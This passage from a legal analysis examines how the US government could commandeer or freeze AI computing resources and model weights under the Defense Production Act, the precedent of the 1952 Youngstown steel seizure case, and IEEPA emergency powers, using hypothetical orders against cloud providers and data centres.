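| Bank | 27,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Drug company | 18,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

With equal cuts, a job that would have taken the AI developer 30 days takes 45, assuming the work divides neatly across fewer machines. If the developer has negotiated a better place in the queue, the job still takes 30 days. Customers can influence few other parts of the process in advance, and a better place only puts them ahead of other unrated customers.

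Earlier rated orders would change the result. Suppose 65,000 of the 90,000 promised accelerators already belong to DO jobs. A new DO order can then use only the 10,000 idle accelerators and the 25,000 in unrated use, leaving it 5,000 short. The provider must refuse the requested date and offer the earliest one it can meet. If the new order is rated DX, the provider takes the missing 5,000 from the DO customers, and its unrated customers lose all 25,000 of theirs.

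The government gets 30 days of computing, but the provider still owns the machines and employs the staff who run them. When the 30 days end, the provider can return the machines to its usual customers. The government does not acquire those customers' contracts or any weights they have stored with the provider. If the government instead placed a rated order with a chip manufacturer for 40,000 new accelerators, it would be buying the chips and would own them, and other buyers would wait longer for theirs.

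At the 2 dollars an hour assumed for the example promise, the government pays the provider 57.6 million dollars for the month. The provider loses 43.2 million in rent from the displaced customers, but its revenue still rises by 14.4 million because the government also pays for machines that had been idle. The provider therefore has no obvious financial reason to fight the order. The displaced customers do have one, but they are not the ones who received the order.

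### What happens to a company that disobeys

Anyone who wilfully disobeys Title I, or a rule or order under it, can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company. The 40,000 accelerators in the example bring in $10,000 in rent every seven and a half minutes. A general federal sentencing law probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, which is still less than three hours' rent.

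The prison term is harder for an executive to ignore. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the order would be in contempt. This is a much stronger threat than the fine for a business that depends on government goodwill and public investors.

### Why displaced customers can seldom sue

The bank in the example has a contract for 27,000 accelerators and may receive none. It will probably get no compensation from the government, for the same reason that Omnia got none for its steel. Section 707 of the DPA also largely stops the bank from suing the provider.

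Under that section, nobody is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A provider that doubts whether an order is lawful can therefore obey it safely, but takes all the risk if it refuses. This makes sense in a war, when officials can't wait to satisfy each supplier's lawyers, but it also means that a bad order may never come before a judge.

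The best-known case on the section arose from Eastern Air Lines' order of nearly 100 jets in the 1960s from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. About 90 arrived late, by an average of roughly 80 days. The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War, because suppliers of engines and parts had put military work first. They had often done so without a formal rated order, since officials preferred to press companies informally, a practice known as jawboning. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

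In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned the award and ordered a new trial. It held, among other things, that the DPA could excuse delays from complying with the government's informal requests as well as its formal orders. Companies knew that the government could impose a rating if they did not cooperate, and Congress had given the executive wide discretion in setting priorities. McDonnell Douglas still had to prove that military work had caused the delays.

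If other courts followed this reasoning, a cloud provider could displace a customer after a phone call and then rely on section 707. That would be worse for the customer than a formal order, because there might be no document to challenge. But the ruling came from one appeals court and concerned a settled government policy during a large war. A court might well refuse to extend it to a vague request from a single official.

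Section 707's protection from liability also has limits. The provider in the example needs 30,000 machines from its customers. If it takes 35,000 and rents the extra 5,000 to someone who pays more, compliance did not cause that part of the breach. Section 707 mentions damages and penalties but not refunds, so a customer could probably recover money it prepaid for computing it never received.

Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders later paid to settle claims by veterans, and two of them asked the government to cover the cost. The Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), because section 707 gives suppliers a defence against claims but does not require the government to reimburse them if they lose money anyway.

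### An act that keeps expiring

Congress has always given the DPA an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The longer lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, during the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush responded in January 1991 with an executive order that delegated the priority powers in older statutes, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act. The government can fall back on those statutes during a lapse, but they fit computing badly, so a lapse weakens its position there more than it does for ammunition.

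Title I of the Act can expire, but four sections are permanent: 50 U.S.C. 4514, which mainly bars wage and price controls that Congress has not authorized; 4557, the liability shield; 4558, on voluntary agreements between companies and the government; and 4565, on reviewing foreign investment.

Most of the act lapsed again on 30 September 2025. Ramish and colleagues explain that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one during the lapse. Existing rated contracts kept their priority because section 717(c) preserves obligations that a company and the government entered into before the lapse. Agencies could arguably even place new rated orders under a broad contract that already had a rating. A cloud provider that accepted a three-year rated contract the day before a lapse would still have to perform it, and the liability shield would still protect the provider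 against claims from the customers it displaced.

The lapse ended on 12 November 2025, when the President signed the funding law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law extended the DPA to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence act that followed extended it to 30 September.

Congress moved the date again in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August 2026 and the House 370 to 48 on 1 September. The President signed it the next day. In the text that the U.S. Congress printed for the House vote, Section 2004 replaces 30 September with 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else in the DPA.

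### The reform bill

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the act further, until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026. As of 13 August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would remove the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a). The President would then have to judge that an order or allocation was necessary for national defence. Because he would still make that judgment himself, the change might matter more to courts interpreting the act than to procurement officials in their daily work. The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000.

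The bill's strictest new condition would require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency before the President could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Control could last a year, with an extension of up to 180 days. The bill as introduced places this condition in section 101(b), which covers only control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on the priority powers generally. Under the bill's text, the order for 40,000 accelerators would not require an emergency.

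Under a less noticed clause, agencies could waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. Since the grounds for refusing an order are in regulations, an agency might try to waive them for advanced chips or AI services, which could weaken a company's position.

In late November, less than three weeks before the December deadline, Congress still had to agree on overall spending totals for the 2027 fiscal year (Beinart 2026, in *Coons*, 23 November). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) had listed another short funding extension, perhaps into January or March, among the likely outcomes. Such a law could also extend the DPA, as the September one did, but Congress would have to include it expressly.

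The reform bill, H.R. 7688, has to pass before the current Congress ends. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again and repeat the committee vote.

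## 1952: the steel seizure case and the limits on acting without Congress

Nineteen months after the Defense Production Act became law, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry without relying on that act or any other statute. The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is still the leading case on what a president can do to private property without authorization from Congress.

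### The strike and the order

In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract. The union postponed a strike planned for the end of December while the federal Wage Stabilization Board worked out a proposed settlement. The union accepted the terms the board proposed in March 1952, but the companies rejected them. The union then called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

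American troops had been fighting in Korea for almost two years. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Existing contracts, including those with customers waiting for steel, remained in force unless Sawyer directed otherwise.

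Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and invited Congress to choose another course, but Congress took no action.

### The statutes Truman did not use

Truman had at least three statutes to choose from. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act let him order steel for the armed forces and seize the mills of any company that did not supply it. Title II of the Defense Production Act, which had not yet lapsed, let the government condemn land and buildings through the courts. The government's lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

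Truman's avoidance of Taft-Hartley is easy to understand, since Congress had passed it over his veto and the union had already put off its strike for 99 days. It is harder to explain why he did not use section 18. Justice Clark noted that it covered suppliers that failed to deliver as well as those that refused, so a strike could have triggered it. It could also work quickly. In September 1918, under a similar earlier statute, officials served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enamelling company and seized its plant the same day. The government never explained to the Court why it could not have done something similar in 1952.

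While writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had also considered an amendment giving presidents a general power to seize strike-bound industries, but the House rejected it by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft said he would rather pass a special law if a particular emergency required it.

### Why Truman lost

The Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Black, writing for the majority, reasoned that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it was not relying on a statute, so it needed a constitutional basis. Black accepted that military commanders have broad powers in a theatre of war, but he did not accept that those powers extend to keeping factories open at home. He also rejected reliance on the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because Truman was carrying out his own policy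 instead of one that Congress had enacted. Black observed that the order read like a statute, since it gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules and authorised an official to make more of them.

This test is clear, but most of the majority did not fully accept it. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, counts only Black and Justice Douglas as insisting on specific authority for a seizure. The other four left open, to varying degrees, what a president could do alone in a different emergency. A developer that relied on Black's opinion alone would overestimate its protection.

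Justice Frankfurter based his vote on the history of seizure legislation. He counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorised the seizure of industrial facilities, always with limits on when the power could be used or how long it lasted. He read the 1947 debates as a deliberate refusal to give the President this power, as binding as if the Taft-Hartley Act had expressly denied it.

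Frankfurter accepted that a long, unbroken practice, known to Congress and never challenged, could help define a president's powers. In 1915, the Court had upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from sale because presidents had done the same 252 times over 80 years. But Frankfurter found only three earlier seizures comparable to Truman's, all between June and December 1941.

Frankfurter's use of the 1947 vote is open to question. Legislators reject amendments for many reasons, and a rejected amendment is not a law. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court warned against using failed proposals to interpret an earlier statute. But Frankfurter's argument is stronger than most of this kind because Congress had also enacted an alternative to seizure, the 80-day delay.

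### Jackson's categories

Justice Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, agreed with Black's result but thought that a president's powers vary with what Congress has done. He described three situations, with a different test for each:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The President then has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate. Courts presume that the act is valid, and the challenger has a heavy burden. If the President still loses, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
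2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share authority with him. The outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The act conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The President has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no right to control the matter.

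Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category. The government had conceded that Congress had not authorised it, and he thought Congress had legislated too thoroughly on seizing property to be considered silent. Truman had used none of the procedures Congress had created for suppliers that failed to fill government orders, for property the government wanted to condemn, and for strikes that threatened the wider economy.

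The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls this approach the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. The centre is not a neutral source on Jackson, but later courts have often used his categories. The categories are less precise than they look. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case about frozen Iranian assets, the Supreme Court described them as parts of a spectrum. Lawyers must still decide when Congress's silence amounts to disapproval, and the justices in 1952 disagreed about that even though they read the same statutes.

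### Vinson's case for the seizure

Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts that a government lawyer claimed in the trial court that Truman could act on inherent power alone. Chief Justice Vinson, who dissented with Justices Reed and Minton, made a more careful argument. Congress had appropriated 130 billion dollars for defence and military aid since June 1950, and had separately told the President to control inflation. A strike would have stopped the weapons programme, while averting it with a large price rise for the companies would have undermined the price controls. Truman seized the mills to carry out both policies until Congress decided what to do.

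The facts favoured Chief Justice Vinson's dissent. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that a stoppage would quickly cut weapons production, and showed that 35 per cent of the output of one form of steel went into ammunition, most of it for Korea. The companies submitted nothing to contradict the government's evidence. No statute forbade the seizure. Truman had told Congress immediately and promised to accept its decision, so Vinson compared the seizure to a court order that preserves the existing position until a case is heard. He also pointed out that presidents since Washington had acted first and explained themselves to Congress afterwards.

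One of those precedents was embarrassing for Jackson, who as Attorney General in 1941 had defended Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation factory in terms much like Vinson's. Jackson replied that the company had binding defence contracts and had all but agreed to the seizure, and that he would not let his earlier "partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge.

Vinson's argument has a serious weakness in how it treats inaction by Congress. If a president can seize property until Congress objects, opponents need a majority in both chambers to pass a law ending the seizure, and then two-thirds of each to override his veto. If he has to ask first, he needs a majority to agree with him. Truman reduced this problem by promising to respect Congress's decision, but another president might not do so.

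### Three orders against a data centre

Suppose hackers are attacking the electricity grid, and the President seizes a data centre in Texas to use its accelerators to defend the grid, citing his constitutional powers but no statute. His lawyers would argue that Congress has never addressed the seizure of data centres, which would put the order in Jackson's zone of twilight.

The owner would reply that Congress has addressed how the government may obtain computing, through priority orders under the Defense Production Act and, if their conditions are met, the plant-seizure statutes. On this view, the President has ignored the procedures available to him, as Truman did. But if the owner also argues that the plant-seizure statutes do not cover data centres, it helps the government claim that Congress left a gap. The owner's best evidence is therefore the Defense Production Act, which clearly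 covers services.

The order probably belongs in the category of acts that conflict with Congress's will, but several facts could change that. A lapse of the Defense Production Act, like the one in autumn 2025, would remove the most obvious alternative and make the claim of a gap more plausible. An attack about to cause widespread deaths would also help the President, because Clark thought the President's independent power depended on the gravity of the emergency where Congress had prescribed no procedure. Frankfurter left open whether a short seizure could be lawful if it ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Under Douglas's reasoning, Congress could make the seizure lawful by approving it afterward.

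Now suppose that the country is at war and the President orders supplies from the data centre's owner under the wartime plant-seizure statute. The owner refuses, the statute covers both the supplies and the building, and the President takes possession. Congress has authorised this seizure, so the owner has little prospect of getting the building back by claiming that the President acted without Congress.

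The statute's conditions matter because, if the owner had not refused the order, the seizure would move from the category most favourable to the President to the least favourable. Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804) for this point. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships bound for French ports, and the navy, on the President's instructions, captured one sailing from a French port. The Court held the capture unlawful, although Chief Justice Marshall thought it might have been lawful if Congress had passed no statute.

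A single seizure can also include acts that fall into different categories. The plant-seizure statutes do not mention copying weights, so the owner should challenge any copying separately.

For the third order, suppose that Congress debates an AI emergency law. It votes down a clause that would let the President seize data centres, and instead lets him ask a court to suspend a dangerous training run for 80 days. He later seizes a data centre to stop such a run. The President would probably lose in court, because the facts closely resemble those of the 1952 steel seizure case.

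The President's position would be stronger if the clause had merely died in committee, or if Congress had passed no alternative. It might even be stronger if members had voted against the clause because they thought he already had the power. Vinson said some opponents of a seizure amendment gave that reason for rejecting it in 1941. An express ban in the statute would leave much less room for argument, because the President would then have to show that he alone had authority over the subject. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), but that case concerned the recognition of foreign states, a very different subject from the control of an American company's computers.

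### The limits of the owners' victory

*Youngstown* restrains presidents but leaves Congress free to authorize seizures. Justice Black thought it "beyond question" that Congress could adopt the policy Truman had ordered. After the ruling, Truman asked Congress for the power to seize the mills, but Congress did not grant it. The workers went on strike for 53 days, then settled on much the same terms the union had proposed four months earlier. Congress could choose to grant a seizure power over AI weights and compute, and Jackson's opinion would support a president who met the new law's conditions.

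The case also protected companies that had objected immediately, obeying Sawyer's orders under protest and going to court. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's acquisition of shares in companies that agreed to it. An AI developer that depends on government contracts might also agree to cooperate. It would then struggle to argue that the government had seized its property, and the steel ruling gives no obvious claim to a customer or trustee who disagreed.

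An owner has good reason to seek an injunction, a court order that would stop the seizure, before suing for compensation. Douglas argued that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. Black noted that earlier cases made it doubtful whether owners could recover compensation when officials took property unlawfully. An owner who proved that the President had no authority could therefore weaken its own claim for payment. A federal appeals court reduced this risk in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998) by allowing some claims over acts that were unlawful but within an official's general duties, though it did not eliminate it.

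### How quickly the courts acted

The steel companies got a final answer in 55 days, which is extremely fast for a constitutional case.

| Date in 1952 | What happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Truman orders the seizure | 0 |
| 9 April | A district judge refuses to block it immediately | 1 |
| 30 April | Another district judge, David Pine, issues an injunction; the appeals court suspends it the same day | 22 |
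| 3 May | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | 25 |
| 12–13 May | The Court hears argument | 34–35 |
| 2 June | The Court rules against Truman | 55 |

The government kept the mills for most of that period, including the 33 days after Pine's injunction. This did the owners limited harm because a steel mill is easy to return. Once Sawyer left, the companies would control the same furnaces again.

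Returning a seized data centre would not erase any copies of the model weights that officials had already made. At 10 gigabits a second, they could copy a one-terabyte weights file in about 13 minutes. They could finish before the developer's lawyers had drafted a complaint, and the first judge to hear the case might refuse to intervene, as happened in the steel case in 1952.

A court order can come too late even when the judge rules on the day the lawsuit is filed. In March 2025, a federal judge in Washington ruled within hours of a suit by detainees, ordering officials to halt deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. Planes carrying some of the deportees had already left, and the government delivered those deportees to a prison in El Salvador.

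### Whether a court could undo the copying

A court could still order the government to return or destroy the copies. In *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities obtained copies of private recordings while the church was appealing against their disclosure. The Supreme Court held that the appeal could continue because a judge could order this remedy. The justices recognised that it would be only partial, since officials might already have learned what was on the tapes.

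A developer that won its case could ask for the same order, along with a ban on using the weights and a sworn account of where every copy had gone. Officials who disobeyed would risk contempt of court. Compliance would be hard to verify if the copies were on classified systems, and the government might withhold the details as state secrets. A contractor or an allied government might also have received a copy.

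A dispute over baseball players' drug tests shows that a court order to give up seized records can come too late to keep them secret. In 2004 federal agents with a warrant for the records of ten players took the results of hundreds more. The courts eventually ordered the government to give up the extra records, but by then news organisations had published the names of several players, citing unnamed sources.

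Another difficulty with weights is that officials can use a model before they delete it. They might train a second model on its answers or use it to find security holes in other software. A judge could order them to delete the second model too, if the developer could prove where it came from, but could not make them forget the security holes they had found.

A narrow early order against copying would be much more useful. On 3 May 1952, the Supreme Court let Sawyer keep the mills temporarily but barred him from changing the workers' terms unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge could similarly let the government use a developer's accelerators but forbid it to copy or delete the weights until the court had ruled. Such an order would barely hinder the government if it really wanted only the machines. The developer would also have a strong argument for urgency, since one reason Black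 gave for deciding the steel case early was that the owners' losses might not be measurable in money.

Deletion could do even more lasting damage. If officials destroyed every copy of a model, a court could award money but could not restore the file. A developer with a secure copy elsewhere would still have the model if it won in court.

### Would courts defer more in a real war?

The Korean War was large, but Congress had not declared it, and the government did not rely on the powers that come with a declared war. Justice Burton, who voted against Truman, expressly left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or in a total war. A future government would emphasise that reservation if a foreign state had attacked the United States.

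Some court decisions support more deference to the president. In 1871 the Court accepted that army officers could seize river steamers during the Civil War out of urgent military necessity, provided the government paid for them. In 1944 a federal judge in Kentucky upheld the seizure of a company that made radio tubes, and said the seizure would have been lawful even without a statute. Judges are also understandably reluctant to deny a president equipment that his commanders say they need during a war.

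Jackson noted that the Constitution gives Congress, not the President, the power to raise and support armies, which he took to include deciding how to supply them. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment allows the military to house soldiers in private homes only as the law prescribes. Jackson was also alarmed by the idea that a president could send troops abroad on his own authority and then use their needs to justify taking control of industry at home. He suspected that emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies", and recalled that German governments had suspended constitutional rights more than 250 times in the 13 years before Hitler ended them altogether.

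Later cases partly support him. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Justice O'Connor cited *Youngstown* when she wrote that a state of war does not give the President a blank cheque over citizens' rights. Two years later, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Court rejected the military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up to try detainees, because they broke rules Congress had made. But both decisions came slowly. The government had held Yaser Hamdi for more than two years before the Court ruled that he was entitled to contest his detention.

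Courts have deferred most to the President when Congress supported him. In the notorious *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Clark listed it among the cases in which Congress had expressly authorised the government's action. The Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018. In a major war, a broad new statute would therefore pose a greater risk to a developer than a president claiming power to act without one.

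Jackson's reply is also hard to apply to AI. He would have given a president the "widest latitude" to use force against the outside world, but much less to intervene in an economic dispute at home. If foreign hackers were copying a model from a data centre in Texas, a government takeover of the building would be both defence against a foreign enemy, as the President could argue, and the seizure of an American business, as the owner would.

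## 1976 to 2026: emergency control of property with a foreign interest

In the early 1970s, congressional investigators found that the United States had officially been in a state of emergency for over four decades. Congress then passed two laws to limit presidents' emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president declares, renews and ends an emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is one of the laws a president can use after declaring an emergency, and it covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. Presidents have used IEEPA to freeze the assets of hostile governments, terrorists and hackers. It could also apply to a fund held for an AI system and, depending on the facts, to weights and compute.

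The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress extended that wartime law to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, which gave presidents sweeping control over domestic as well as international transactions (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). IEEPA kept much of the peacetime power over foreign-connected property but dropped the power over purely domestic dealings, so it does not cover a developer whose property has no foreign connection.

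### How an emergency begins and ends

A president can declare an emergency alone. Under the National Emergencies Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the emergency ends if he proclaims its end, if Congress enacts a law ending it, or if he lets an anniversary pass without renewing it. To renew it, he only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress within the 90 days before the anniversary. Casey and colleagues report that by January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and that 39 were still in force. The first, over the hostages in Iran, dates from 1979.

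The 1976 act originally let both chambers end an emergency by a resolution that the President could not veto. After the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in *Chadha*, Congress changed the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, the chambers seem to treat this as a chance to vote if a member introduces a resolution.

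When an emergency ends, penalties already incurred under it survive, as do actions not yet complete. A separate section of IEEPA lets the President keep property frozen afterward if he finds this necessary because of claims involving the foreign country.

IEEPA also requires the emergency to concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with a source wholly or substantially outside the United States. The U.S. Code requires a new declaration for each new threat, so a president could not use an old emergency over drug trafficking to freeze AI weights. A foreign intelligence service's theft of a model would easily meet the foreign-source requirement, but the same model's escape through its American developer's mistake would be hard to fit within it. The government has argued that courts can't review a declaration at all.

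### What the President can do to the property

Section 1702(a)(1)(B), the main grant of power, lists verbs and the dealings in property to which they apply, including holding, using, transferring and exporting it. The U.S. Code does not define the verbs. The examples in the table are hypothetical, and each assumes a foreign interest in the property.

| Words of the statute | What they let the President do | Example |
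|---|---|---|
| "investigate" | Find out about a transaction | Ask who paid into a model's fund |
| "block during the pendency of an investigation" | Freeze property while officials are still establishing the facts | Freeze the fund before they know who benefits from it |
| "regulate" | Allow dealings on conditions, often under a licence | Let a foreign-owned data centre serve only approved customers |
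| "direct and compel" | Order somebody to act | Make a bank transfer a frozen account |
| "nullify, void" | Cancel a transaction or a right | Cancel a sale of accelerators |
| "prevent or prohibit" | Forbid a dealing | Stop a developer from running models on a foreign company's chips |

These powers apply to any person or property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". That includes an American trustee living in Geneva and a Swiss trustee's account in New York. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most freezes and issues the licences.

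Courts have usually refused to compensate owners of frozen property because the owners keep title to it. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a Cypriot businessman held stock options that expired while a freeze on Libyan assets stopped him from exercising them. A federal appeals court awarded him nothing. A right to computing time in a particular month could also expire during a freeze.

Confiscation, which transfers title to the government, has much stricter conditions. Congress added this power in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The President can use it only while the United States is fighting an armed conflict, or after an attack on it by another country or by foreign nationals. He can confiscate only the property of foreigners who he determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used the power in March 2003 to take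 frozen Iraqi government accounts, intending to spend the money on Iraq's people and reconstruction. This power would not let a president take an American developer's weights, though he could take servers in the United States that belong to a foreign attacker.

IEEPA also protects people who obey it. Complying with an order is a "full acquittance and discharge" of an obligation to the extent of the compliance, and nobody is liable for acting in good faith under the statute. A trustee that hands over money as instructed therefore no longer owes it to the beneficiary. If the order only freezes the money, the better reading is that the trustee is excused for the delay but still owes the debt, since it still has the money.

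The civil penalty for a violation can be twice the value of the transaction, so a trustee that paid out a frozen 10 million dollars could owe 20 million. A wilful violation can also bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Dames & Moore: the President cancels private rights

A freeze also affects people who have claims on the frozen property. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, had studied sites for a nuclear power plant under a contract with Iran's atomic energy organisation, which ended the contract in 1979. StudyBuddy Pro's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* gives the company's claim as $3,436,694.30 plus interest.

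In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter declared an emergency and blocked the Iranian government's property (*Dames & Moore v. Regan*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1981). Treasury regulations voided any unlicensed attachment of that property, meaning a court order that holds a defendant's property as security for a claim. The Treasury then gave creditors a general licence to sue Iran and obtain attachments, but not final judgments, and kept the right to revoke the licence. Dames & Moore sued that December and obtained attachments against Iranian property.

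Under a deal made in January 1981, Iran released the hostages, and the United States agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts, cancel the attachments and transfer the frozen assets. Claimants would go instead to a new international tribunal, with 1 billion dollars of the Iranian money set aside to pay its awards. Carter ordered the transfers, and in February President Reagan confirmed Carter's orders and suspended the claims. Dames & Moore had meanwhile won its case in the trial court, but the judge cancelled its attachments and stopped it from collecting.

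The company then sued the Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan. The Supreme Court heard the case on 24 June 1981 and ruled for the government eight days later, shortly before the deadline for transferring the assets. Justice Rehnquist treated the attachments and the claims separately.

On the attachments, Rehnquist relied on the text of IEEPA, which let the President "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer. Carter had therefore acted with Congress's authorisation, the strongest of Jackson's categories. The company argued that Congress had meant only to let presidents freeze property temporarily. Rehnquist answered that a freeze keeps foreign assets available as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations, which would be worth little if creditors could each claim a piece. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints parts of this reasoning. Rehnquist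 also held that the government owed nothing for the lost attachments, because the company had obtained them under a licence that the Treasury could revoke and so had never had an unconditional right to them.

The suspension of claims was harder to justify. Rehnquist accepted that IEEPA did not authorise it, because a lawsuit for money is not itself a dealing in Iranian property. An 1868 law on Americans held abroad did not authorise it either. He still upheld the suspension because Congress had passed related laws giving presidents wide discretion in foreign crises and had long accepted that presidents could settle citizens' claims against other countries. Presidents had made at least ten such settlements since 1952. He also took into account that claimants had another forum. The Court left open whether the suspension might eventually require compensation.

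In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, all nine justices accepted that the President could do what he did. PastPaperHero's account of the case gives the vote as 8–1, but Justice Powell, who dissented in part, objected only to ruling out compensation for the attachments.

The ruling on the attachments follows closely from the statute. The ruling on the claims is harder to reconcile with the steel seizure case, where several justices read Congress's legislation as an implied refusal of the power to seize. In 1981 the Court counted related legislation and congressional silence in the President's favor. The difference is easier to defend because presidents had settled foreign claims since 1799, whereas Truman could cite only a few recent seizures. Even so, if an American developer sued a foreign government over stolen weights, the President could bargain away the lawsuit in an agreement about AI.

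### Learning Resources: the limits of "regulate"

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs. They included a tariff of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Two small businesses brought one challenge, and five small businesses and 12 states brought another.

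On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the power to "regulate ... importation" does not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution leaves taxation to Congress, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The tariffs remained in force until the ruling because the lower courts had put their own decisions on hold (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

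Roberts also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear words from Congress before they read a statute as granting a vast power. The Court had used it in 2023 to stop the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt. Roberts thought the tariffs were an even bigger question. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half-century, and the government claimed that trade deals worth $15 trillion could depend on them. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes and another for tariffs based on their effect on foreign affairs, though he left room for a different answer on other foreign-affairs powers.

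Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | The President needs clear authorisation and has none |
| Gorsuch | No | The same; the doctrine protects Congress's lawmaking power from the executive |
| Barrett | No | The same; the doctrine is a way of reading words in context |
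| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Congress was clear enough, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) notes that four opinions embrace the doctrine, each in a different way. But no majority supported using it to decide this case. A developer that challenged an IEEPA order on the doctrine alone would start with three sympathetic justices, three who have resisted the doctrine, and three who would not apply it to foreign affairs.

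The majority's reading of the text also protects a developer less than the result suggests. Justice Kagan multiplied IEEPA's nine verbs by its eleven kinds of dealing and counted 99 things a president can do. Apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises revenue, which is why tariffs did not fit. Freezing a fund, forbidding the use of foreign-owned chips and cancelling a transfer all fit easily. Justice Kavanaugh complained that a president could still block every import from China but not charge one dollar on any of them, and nobody in the majority denied the power to block.

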